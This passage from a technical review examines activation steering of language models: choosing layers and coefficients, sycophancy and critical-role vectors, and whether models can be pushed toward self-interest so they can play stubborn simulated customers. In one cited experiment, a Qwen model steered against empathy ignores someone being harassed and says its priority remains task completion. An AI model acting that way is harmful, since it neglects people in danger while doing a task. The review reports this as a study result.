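| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 10.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Layer 20 had the highest average and was best for eight of the ten traits. Nearly half of its lead over layer 15 came from carelessness, and steering barely changed self-interest at any layer. Knowing the best layer for a trait that responds well to steering may therefore be little help in choosing a layer for a trait that resists it.

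The vectors differ in length across layers, so the same α can change the activations by different amounts. This probably doesn't explain the result. Activations usually grow larger in later layers, so if only the size of the change mattered, layer 25 should have done at least as well as layer 20.

The exact layer doesn't seem critical as long as it is close to the best one. In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, steering towards "outgoing" scored between 80 and 85 at layers 18 to 22, compared with 66 at layer 15 and 64 at layer 25.

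Many researchers skip this search and use a layer near the middle. Wu and Henriksson steered at about half the depth of each model, and Kelkar and colleagues also used the middle. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. A middle layer would have been a poor choice for Qwen2.5-7B, where steering at layer 15 gained about a third as much as steering at layer 20.

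He and colleagues chose layers using a criterion better suited to simulating a customer. They generated a ten-turn conversation for each candidate layer and asked five people which conversation showed the trait most clearly. This tests whole conversations, but the one that shows the trait most clearly may not show it most steadily or realistically.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) argue that the best layer to steer at depends on the prompt as well as the trait. Their hybrid method steers at two layers, one fixed for each trait and one chosen for each prompt.

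To find the fixed layer, they give the model neutral prompts that don't mention the trait, apply a very small push at each layer in turn, and see how the probabilities of the next token change. They combine three measures:

- the straight-line distance between the probabilities before and after the push;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities before and after, which gives more weight to tokens that were already likely;
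- the share of prompts for which the most likely token changes.

The layer with the highest combined score becomes the fixed layer for that trait. For each new prompt, the method also picks the layer where steering changes the model's raw next-token scores most. It then steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 for the fixed layer and 0.2 for the one chosen for the prompt. Bhandari and colleagues call these weights a heuristic.

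A weakness of this method is that all of its measures score larger changes in the output higher, whether or not the change is towards the trait, so a layer where almost any push disrupts the text could score well. The method could also have uneven effects in a long conversation, because the prompt gets longer with every turn and the layer chosen for it might change from one reply to the next.

### Choosing a coefficient

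Published coefficients differ enormously, even for the same layer of the same model.

| Study | Model | Layer | Length of vector | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | as extracted | 1 to 2 |
| Wu and Henriksson | Qwen3-32B | 32 | as extracted | 2 |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 32 | scaled to 1 | 200 |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 22 | scaled to 1 | 2,000 |

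A coefficient of 200 is not necessarily a hundred times as strong as a coefficient of 2. Wu and Henriksson used the raw difference between the two means, whatever its length. Kelkar and colleagues first divided each vector by its length, giving a unit vector u = v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Since

αv = (α‖v‖)u

a coefficient of α on a raw vector is equivalent to α‖v‖ on the unit vector. In the toy example, 0.5 on the raw vector is the same push as 1.12 on the unit vector. If Wu and Henriksson's raw vector had a length of 100, their coefficient of 2 would equal Kelkar and colleagues' 200. Without knowing its length, a reader can't tell which push was larger.

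Raw vectors also vary in length from trait to trait. More extreme replies tend to give a longer vector, and replies that fail to show the trait shorten it. The same α can therefore push the same model strongly towards one trait and weakly towards another.

A coefficient's effect also depends on the size of the model's activations, so scaling every vector to the same length doesn't make coefficients comparable between models either. Adding a vector of length 200 changes an activation of length 500 much more than one of length 5,000. Kelkar and colleagues used coefficients a tenth the size for Qwen as for Gemma because Qwen's activations were smaller at the steered layer, though they set the exact ratio by watching for when the text broke down. In a side test, they accidentally kept Gemma's coefficient of 2,000 when adding a random vector to Qwen, and all 16 replies turned into repetition.

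The same coefficient also affects some models more than others. Wu and Henriksson used a coefficient of 2 throughout when their models wrote short school answers. Steering towards a trait changed the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B and 0.021 in Qwen3-32B.

Researchers try a range of coefficients and choose one by rules that differ between studies. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range after finding that large coefficients made the writing worse. Bhandari and colleagues looked for the largest coefficient that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above on a five-point scale, whether they were strengthening or weakening the trait. They also scaled their coefficients relative to an overall gain of 8, which is yet another convention.

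Kelkar and colleagues chose their settings on one set of sycophancy questions and measured the results on another, although some questions appeared in both sets across repeated runs. For each coefficient, they compared the trait vector with ten random vectors of the same length, then chose the setting where the trait vector's effect stood out most from the random ones. This helps separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of any disturbance of that size.

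A coefficient chosen to preserve fluency isn't directly comparable to one chosen for the largest effect on sycophancy, even if the vectors have the same length. A fairer comparison between papers would need the size of each added vector relative to the activation, α‖v‖ / ‖h‖, and trait and coherence scores at several strengths.

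## Which direction makes a model less accommodating?

A researcher who wants a less accommodating model can choose between several vectors. Subtracting a sycophancy vector works to some extent, and so does adding a vector for a role such as Skeptic, although the two vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Low agreeableness is another candidate, but agreeableness and sycophancy are less closely connected than their names suggest.

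### Do disagreeable characters agree less?

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested the connection with written characters rather than vectors. They described 275 characters, from a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling factories to a monk who prays for the suffering. Thirteen open-weight models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, rated each character's agreeableness on 40 questionnaire items about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The models then played each character and answered 4,950 messages in which a user stated a debatable opinion and asked for agreement. Agreeing scored 1, disagreeing 0, and partial answers 0.5.

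In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B (r = 0.87). Three models showed the reverse: GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48), Yi 6B (−0.29) and Gemma 3 1B (−0.20). Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played.

Some of these exceptions may come from the questionnaire. Yi and Gemma gave the 275 characters very similar agreeableness scores, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores may barely distinguish the monk from the asset stripper. That can't explain the exception for GPT-OSS, whose scores were as spread out as Llama's.

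The strong correlation in Llama also hides a small difference. The more agreeable half of its characters averaged 0.09 for agreement and the less agreeable half 0.01, while Llama with no character at all averaged 0.36. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half agreed with users less, on average, than the model did without a character. Playing a character therefore usually reduced agreement, though not always: in OLMo 3 7B, at least 4.7% of the characters raised it. (The abstract reports a largest effect size, Cohen's d, of 2.33, but the largest in the tables is 1.28. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.)

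The characters also differed in their opinions, which complicates the result. An asset stripper might reject a user's view on inequality because he holds the opposite view, and a monk might sincerely share it. Neither answer is much evidence of how readily the character gives way.

The link is weaker in people's impressions of chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with ratings of its agreeableness. Agreeableness had a similar correlation with uncritical agreement (0.48) but a lower one with obsequiousness (0.29).

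Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, looked for the connection inside four small models. They used HEXACO, a personality scheme with six dimensions instead of five, and compared the vector for each dimension with one for sycophancy. Their measure was cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The sycophancy vector was closest to the extraversion vector, not the agreeableness vector. These results are preliminary and come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues had not yet tested whether steering along any of the personality vectors changes sycophancy.

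### Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether a steering vector has to be made from examples of sycophancy to reduce it. They took vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) from a published library made without sycophancy labels. For comparison, they used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs.

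The test used 300 philosophy questions from the PhilPapers set. In each one, a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Gemma 2 27B picked option A 93% of the time, so Kelkar and colleagues showed every question with the answers in both orders. A model that always picked A would then match the user exactly half the time.

Their main measure is the sycophancy logit:

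s = log p(answer that matches the user) − log p(other answer)

Gemma's average logit was 1.01 before steering, so the user's answer was typically about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Qwen 3 32B averaged 3.00, or about 20 times as probable. Before steering, Gemma sided with the user on 59.7% of questions and Qwen on 84%. The table shows how much steering changed the logit and how many percentage points it took off these shares.

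| Vector | Gemma: logit | Gemma: share | Qwen: logit | Qwen: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors, added | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles reduced the logit 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Measured by the share of answers, the roles were 103% as effective as the vector in Gemma but only 62% as effective in Qwen. The judge role accounts for much of the gap between the two measures in Qwen, because it made Qwen considerably less sure of the user's answer but seldom changed which answer Qwen preferred. The share is probably the better guide for a simulated customer, where conceding matters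 more than coming close to conceding.

The random vectors weaken the Qwen result further. Ten random vectors of the same size reduced Qwen's logit by 0.76 on average, about 40% of the three critical roles' average effect, and their effects varied widely. The roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, and the sycophancy vector did no better against its own random controls. In Gemma, where random vectors had little effect, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. All three roles had statistically significant effects in both models, but the tests compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with randomly steered ones. The evidence that the direction matters is therefore much stronger for Gemma.

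Kelkar and colleagues also tried three conformist roles, which might be expected to increase sycophancy. In Gemma, adding Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator raised the logit by only 0.03 on average. Qwen was a poor test because it already sided with users so often. Pacifist also made it repeat itself, and the coefficients chosen for the other two roles steered the model away from those roles.

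Even among the critical roles, a role's name is an unreliable guide to its direction. Adding Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the tuning procedure resulted in subtracting them, which also reduced sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their main averages; including them would lower Gemma's figure from 68% to 59%. In Gemma, Judge is closer to the conformist role Peacekeeper, with a cosine similarity of 0.65, than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate.

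Unexpected signs also occur outside these roles. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which steering worked well for some behaviours and had the opposite effect on others. Adding a Contrarian vector to a new model may therefore make a character less contrary, so both signs are worth testing.

### Different vectors with similar effects

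The role vectors are nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. This range is wider than chance would produce, since two random vectors of 5,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. But even at 0.17, removing the part of a role vector that lies along the sycophancy vector leaves more than 98% of its length.

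This rules out Skeptic being the sycophancy vector under another name. In Gemma, the cosines are zero or slightly positive, so adding a critical role vector adds, if anything, a little of the sycophancy vector, which should make the model more sycophantic. The model became less sycophantic, which suggests that the rest of the role vector caused the reduction.

The two vectors could still work by the same mechanism, because later layers may turn different changes into the same behaviour. One vector comes from contrasting choices between answer letters and the other from contrasting whole replies, and this difference in source text could make the vectors differ even if they represented similar dispositions.

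Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use some simple algebra to show that a vector's effect doesn't reveal a unique direction. Let J be a matrix that describes how small changes to an activation alter the model's scores for the next token. Adding αv changes those scores by approximately αJv. Now suppose that moving along some other direction n changes nothing, so Jn = 0. Then

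J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers the model exactly as v does. The same is true for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

Two vectors can have the same effect even if they are as far apart as Skeptic and the sycophancy vector. For example, if later layers respond only to a vector's first number, the toy bluntness vector (2, −1) has the same effect as (2, 3), although their cosine similarity is only 0.12.

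Real models may not have directions that have no effect at all. J also changes with the text, so a direction that has no effect after one message could have an effect after the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore tested approximate equivalence in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five traits, including agreeableness.

The study compared two agreeableness vectors, one made by subtracting average activations and the other from the direction in which the activations varied most. Their cosine similarity was 0.24 in Qwen and −0.33 in Llama. Yet an automatic classifier gave replies steered with either vector almost the same agreeableness scores, differing by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This is suspicious, especially in Llama, where the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions. A simple explanation is that neither vector had much effect that the classifier could detect.

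Their other results also point to a weakness in the classifier. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the agreeableness vector usually made little difference to the classifier's scores. But in Qwen it moved the next-token scores by a distance of 65, compared with 76 for the agreeableness vector, so it clearly changed the output. In a separate test with different sets of prompts, the same kind of addition shifted the agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations in one set, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noise in the classifier. The algebra is a good reason not to call any vector *the* agreeableness direction, but the experiments don't show that different agreeableness vectors are interchangeable.

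### Sycophancy has separable parts

Sycophancy itself also seems to be several things. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours using simple sums and factual questions:

- sycophantic agreement, such as accepting a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5;
- genuine agreement, which means accepting a claim that is correct;
- praise, such as calling the user brilliant, whether or not the claim is right.

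The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim. They then made a vector for each behaviour by subtracting one average of the model's activations from another.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for agreeing with a truth and going along with a mistake were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The praise vector stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and only later distinguish between the two kinds.

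Steering changed each behaviour with little effect on the others. Averaged over all layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed the rate of false agreement in Qwen3-30B by 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by up to 7.9.

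The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims, so the main experiment steered them toward sycophantic agreement. In a test on multi-turn conversations, steering also made the model defer sooner, by about a quarter of a turn. Neither result shows how well subtracting the vector would stop a model playing a stubborn character from giving way.

An ordinary sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy has separate parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector made from mixed examples overlaps somewhat with each part, so it can shift several together. A researcher may therefore see a sycophancy score improve without knowing whether the model has stopped conceding or only stopped flattering.

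Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, further divided agreement into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. Their test is closer to an argument, in that the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, the user pushes back, and the model either holds its position or gives in.

Whether the choice of direction mattered depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about equally well on both kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. Across the range of coefficients, Llama's opinion vector changed how often the model gave way on opinions by 59 percentage points, while its fact vector changed it by 19.

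When steered with both vectors, each with its own coefficient, Llama gave way on opinions 7% of the time, compared with 14% for a single combined vector. On facts, the rates were 9% and 11%. These are the lowest rates at which the replies remained clear enough to classify. Two coefficients give many more settings to choose from than one, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Vectors for assertiveness

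At least two groups have made vectors for assertiveness, which sounds like the ideal trait for a character that holds its ground, but neither vector clearly represents refusing to concede.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, made an assertiveness vector for two Gemma models from pairs of opposed prompts. In their example, the assertive person communicates confidently and fosters mutual respect, while the unassertive one feels overshadowed and frustrated. A vector made from such prompts could produce a confident, considerate customer who still accepts the agent's first offer. Yang and colleagues evaluated the steered models with personality questionnaires and with safety and bias tests, which don't measure whether a speaker holds a position under pressure.

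In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict how assertive people would find a text, then examined its activations. The most assertive texts fell into two groups, one emotional and one based on evidence and logic. Removing the emotional vector made predictions worse for many kinds of text, while removing the logical vector mainly affected predictions for the logical texts.

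Tsujimura and Tagade had only 25 highly assertive texts, and they used the vectors to disrupt a model that rates text, not to make a speaker more assertive. The ratings came from a project whose instructions, given in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), define assertiveness as clear, decisive and confident language. By that definition, a full concession such as "You're absolutely right, and I was completely wrong" is highly assertive.

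### A stubborn character or a rude one

A general low-agreeableness vector mixes stubbornness, which concerns what a character accepts, with rudeness, which concerns how it speaks. HEXACO can help separate them because it divides agreeableness into narrower scales. People low in flexibility are stubborn, those low in gentleness are critical of others, and those low in patience lose their temper quickly. Jain and colleagues plan to make a separate vector for each scale.

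For a stubborn character, the most relevant starting point is a vector made from conversations in which the model either gave way under pressure or held firm, like those of Baez and colleagues. Subtracting it targets the concession directly. Skeptic is a convenient alternative if the library covers the model, and it seems to keep the model polite. When Kelkar and colleagues added it to Gemma, the model told a user playing John Locke that it "must respectfully disagree", although its multiple-choice answer to the same question didn't change. In a small check on Qwen, Skeptic also did not lead the model to reject true statements. That is good in an assistant, but a stubborn customer sometimes refuses to accept that the agent is right, and reproducing this may require subtracting genuine agreement as well as sycophantic agreement.

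A rude character needs a contrast in tone. Wu and Henriksson's "impolite" vector comes closer to providing one than any of the sycophancy vectors do, because its prompts specify bluntness without courtesy. A vector for low agreeableness may also help, though Feng and colleagues' self-interest vector had almost no effect at any layer they tried.

A tester who needs to control both could write examples that vary them independently, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues varied correctness and praise. Suppose an agent has offered a voucher instead of a refund:

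| | Gives way | Holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "A voucher is fine, thank you." | "Thank you, but I'd still like the refund." |
| Rude | "Fine, send the stupid voucher." | "Keep your stupid voucher. I want the refund." |

The stubbornness vector is the average of the right-hand column minus the average of the left-hand column. Both columns contain the same mixture of civil and rude replies, so the difference in tone largely cancels out. The rudeness vector is the average of the bottom row minus the average of the top row, which balances stubbornness in the same way. A real set would need many groups of four replies, with different subjects and wording.

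The two vectors may still overlap if the model itself associates stubbornness with rudeness. If u is the rudeness vector scaled to length 1 and v is the stubbornness vector, the tester can remove the overlap with

v' = v − (v · u)u

Vennemeyer and colleagues used a version of this step and could still steer each behaviour after removing the directions for the other two. Geometry alone doesn't guarantee what a vector will do, so the tester should then count concessions and insults separately, with both positive and negative coefficients, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

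## How far can steering push a model trained to be agreeable?

In published results, steering moves some models very little and others almost all the way, even within one paper. Feng and colleagues raised one model's self-interest score from 7.7 to only 20.8 out of 100, but report an antagonism score of 4.75 out of 5 for another. They attribute the low score to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful behaviour. There is little evidence for that explanation, and the choice of test questions may affect the score as much.

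### Self-interest barely moves in Qwen

Feng and colleagues also varied the coefficient for each of their ten trait vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is tuned to be helpful. The table shows results for six of the traits, scored out of 100 by the judge model, GPT-4.1-mini.

| Trait vector | Coefficient −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
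| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |

(For self-interest at a coefficient of 1, the paper's comparison of layers gives 10.7 instead of 12.6.)

A coefficient of 1 raised self-interest by 4.9 points out of a possible 92.3, and compassion by 5.1 out of a possible 9.2. Steering achieved 5% of the possible increase for self-interest, more than half for compassion and 83% for carelessness. Self-interest's low starting score can't explain the difference, because carelessness started even lower. The choice of judge can't explain it either, because judge models from Anthropic and Google gave self-interest scores within a point of GPT-4.1-mini's at every coefficient.

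A tester could instead subtract the compassion vector. This lowered the compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8, so the model was still fairly compassionate. Feng and colleagues found a smaller effect when they also added the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1. Subtracting compassion then lowered the agreeableness score only from 91.0 to 85.3. A tester who wants a loud, unsympathetic customer therefore can't assume that two vectors will work as well together as they do separately.

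Feng and colleagues describe self-interest as resistant even at high coefficients, but they tested nothing above 2, and the score was still rising. The first unit of steering added 4.9 points and the second added 8.2. Nervousness also rose mostly in the second step. A coefficient of 3 or 4 might do more, but Bas and Novak (2025) found that trait scores usually peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell as the text lost coherence. Their paper, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, is a version of the study cited earlier as *What Can We Actually Steer?*.

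If Qwen wrote only mildly self-interested examples, the self-interest vector might also have been short. That is not an obvious explanation for poor steering, though, because across 50 behaviours Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

### Why antagonism scored 4.75 in Llama

The score of 4.75 comes from PersonalityBench, an outside test with about 90 situational questions for each personality dimension. Feng and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 to 5, so 4.75 is 94% of the way up the scale. The score doesn't show how far the vector moved Llama, because the paper gives no score for the unsteered model and a simple written prompt also reached 4.75.

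The two tests differ in the model, the name of the trait, the scoring rubric and the questions. A third test in the same paper helps narrow this down. To compare their judge with human raters, Feng and colleagues collected replies to five questions per trait, adapted from a standard personality questionnaire, at each of the four coefficients. Three experts rated the replies from 1 to 5.

On this test, self-interest averaged 2.38 and carelessness 2.22. In the table above, self-interest averaged 11.5 and carelessness 45.9 over the same four coefficients. New questions and a coarser scale reversed the order, apparently in the same model. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings for self-interest correlated at 0.89 with the experts', so the judge probably isn't the problem. The test had only 20 replies per trait and no separate scores for each coefficient, so it can't show how much of the self-interest came from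 steering.

The questions could matter because some give the model no chance to be selfish. Feng and colleagues' sample questions for another trait all ask for advice, such as how a teacher should design a curriculum. If the self-interest questions were similar, the model had nothing of its own to protect, so selfish advice would be harder to give than careless advice.

A model can be more disagreeable when it has competing goals. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, gave the same Qwen model tasks that conflicted with someone else's needs. In one, the model is collecting coins in a game when it sees a person harassing somebody. Qwen stopped to help when an empathy vector was added, but when the vector was subtracted, it acknowledged the harassment and wrote that "my priority remains task completion".

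This shows that steering can make Qwen put its own task ahead of another person when the situation offers that choice. The experiment used only five samples per condition, and Cadile suspects that the vector partly represents lack of focus on the task rather than empathy. Even so, being single-minded about a task is close to what a model needs to play a stubborn customer.

The effect of steering also depends on the form of the answer and the context in the prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) learned Big Five directions from the activations of a model playing 406 fictional characters. The directions reliably changed the model's answers when it chose between fixed options, but had limited influence on free text or when the prompt contained additional context. Both conditions apply to a simulated customer, which writes free text and has a prompt containing a persona,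 an order history and a growing conversation.

A persona prompt might also help. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model along a direction for its preferences, not a trait vector. When the model was playing an evil character, steering raised the evilness score a judge gave it from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default assistant, the score stayed at 1.02, about the lowest possible, at every steering coefficient. The direction strengthened whichever character was active. A self-interest vector might have more effect on a model playing an impatient customer than on a plain assistant, but the finding about added context suggests that it might have less.

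Feng and colleagues' definition of "self-interested" includes being skeptical and direct. That sounds milder than "antagonistic", so steering should produce it more easily, but a judge may not give a merely skeptical reply a high score for self-interest. Keluskar and colleagues found that replacing harsh adjectives with civil ones in their prompts had a large effect. Comparing "self-interested" with "antagonistic" can't show how much wording matters in steering, because the model and the questions also changed.

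Llama may also be easier to move than Qwen. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a group of undesirable behaviours, including manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy, and the average trait score was 71.3 out of 100. They report no unsteered scores, so 71.3, like 4.75, doesn't show how much steering changed the model. It does suggest that a tuned model can show unpleasant traits when steered.

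Of the four explanations, the questions and the rubric have the best support, because changing them together altered the result within one paper. Running Qwen on the PersonalityBench questions, with and without steering, would be an easy way to test how much the choice of model affects the result.

### Is selfishness the reverse of altruism?

Economic games test self-interest better than requests for advice do, because the model can keep something for itself. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B by contrasting its selfless and self-interested answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They added the vector at layer 20, the layer that worked best for Feng and colleagues, while the model played six games.

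In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Without steering it gave $15 on average, and at a coefficient of 3 it gave $55. Subtracting the vector made its choices only slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2. Beyond that, its offers rose in both the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both players with nothing.

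Part of this asymmetry arises because a player who gives $15 can give $85 more but only $15 less. The rise in the Ultimatum Game is also ambiguous, because even a selfish player has a reason to make an offer that the other side will accept. Neither point explains why gifts rose in the Dictator Game.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions inside the model. Suppose x is the altruism vector, s is a separate direction for selfishness, and h is the current activation. Subtracting the altruism vector with strength b changes the reading along s to

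(h − bx) · s = h · s − b(x · s)

If the altruism direction x and the selfishness direction s are at right angles, x · s is zero, so the selfishness reading stays the same however large the steering strength b is. The model becomes less altruistic without becoming more selfish. A model playing a customer, steered this way, might stop thanking the agent but still accept whatever the agent offers.

Prompted replies offer some support for this, since telling the model to be selfish produced altruism ratings and projections similar to those with no instruction. Sun and Zhang leave open whether the model was already about as selfish as the prompts could make it or the altruism vector doesn't measure selfishness.

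Feng and colleagues' vectors for compassion and self-interest pointed in strongly opposed directions, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. But the way they made the vectors may have guaranteed that result. In their published example, they try to suppress a preference for tradition by prompting for innovation, which is the other end of the same dimension. If they treated compassion and self-interest the same way, each vector would be roughly the other with its sign reversed, regardless of how the model represents the two traits.

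A fairer test would compare both traits with ordinary replies, using one vector made from altruistic minus ordinary replies and another from selfish minus ordinary replies. A cosine similarity near −1 would mean that selfishness is the reverse of altruism, and one near 0 would mean that the two are separate.

At large coefficients, the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice, so the rise in offers may partly reflect confusion rather than generosity. Checking whether a random vector of the same length also raises the offers could help test this.

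Adding a vector for a disagreeable trait isn't dependably more effective than subtracting one for a pleasant trait. Feng and colleagues moved the compassion score by 19 points with a coefficient of −1, while adding self-interest with a coefficient of 2 moved the self-interest score by 13. The scales differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason to test both methods.

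### Tough words and soft choices

Negative steering made the model sound more calculating even as it gave more away. At a coefficient of −3, which is in the range where gifts were rising, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per reply in the Dictator Game, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

Positive steering also changed the model's words more than its choices. In the Apology Game, the model has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only 50%.

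The widest gap between the judge's ratings and the model's choices appeared when Sun and Zhang made a second vector, for forgiveness, and tested it in eight situations. In two of them, the model could invest money with a partner who had previously kept everything. The amount it sent would triple, and the partner would decide how much to return. As steering towards forgiveness increased, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. At high coefficients, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious payment of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the partner's difficulties and consider what it might gain from investing.

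Its choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay to punish a partner who had taken too much, and in one where it chose between a reliable and an unreliable partner. A judge that assessed only the tone of the replies would have counted all of these cases as successes.

Most of these mismatches involve a model that sounds kinder than it acts. A model that sounds harsher than it acts would be worse for someone testing a customer-service agent, because a judge scoring bluntness would give a high mark to a rude customer who still takes the voucher. This is another reason to count concessions separately and to record how many offers it took to get each one.

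Sun and Zhang also made vectors for what the model expects of others. Steering with these changed the model's predictions about another player's generosity more than steering with the altruism vector did. Distrust is part of low agreeableness, so such vectors could help a model play a suspicious customer. A vector for expecting bad treatment might make the customer doubt the agent's promises without making it greedy.

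All these results come from one model playing without live opponents, and GPT-4.1-mini both rated the replies and extracted the decisions. A player who makes a single decision faces no pressure to give way, so the games don't test whether a steered negotiator would hold its price through ten rounds of friendly argument.

### A different pattern in small Llama models

Work presented at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop in 2026 gives a more encouraging picture of agreeableness. Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, compared three ways of changing activations in small Llama models with instruction tuning, aiming at both the high and the low end of every Big Five trait:

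- activation addition, which is steering as described so far;
- probe steering, which takes its direction from a classifier trained to recognize the trait;
- directional ablation, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the trait direction.

Only activation addition reliably strengthened and weakened all five traits. Ablation's poor result makes sense for a disagreeable character, because ablation sets the activation's projection onto the agreeableness vector to zero, and removing agreeableness needn't make the reply antagonistic. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the vector makes the projection negative, which ablation can't do.

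Sheta's interventions shifted agreeableness and extraversion most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to shift in either direction. This is nearly the reverse of Feng and colleagues' result, in which nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and self-interest hardly moved. All the models were instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning doesn't always make agreeableness the hard trait to steer.

*The Steerable Self* describes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it is probably an account of the same project and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It reports that activation addition raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. This is an overall figure, so agreeableness may have moved more or less. It's unclear whether 25% means a quarter of the starting score or 25 points on the scale. Qwen's score of 7.7 for self-interest would rise to 9.6 under the first reading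 and 32.7 under the second.

### Is safety training the cause?

Feng and colleagues explain the effect of safety training differently for Qwen and Llama. They argue that in Qwen it blocks self-interest but not carelessness, because it doesn't directly target carelessness. For Llama, they group carelessness with antagonism as traits that conflict with safety training, and they say that steering overcame the conflict.

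They also credit training with making Qwen dependable before any steering. Training that rewards dependable answers presumably discourages careless ones too, yet carelessness was the easiest of the ten traits to induce. Training could still block self-interest more specifically, but the experiment doesn't test this because it has no version of Qwen without the training. The experiment shows that a tuned model started low on self-interest and moved little on one set of questions, and they infer that training was the cause.

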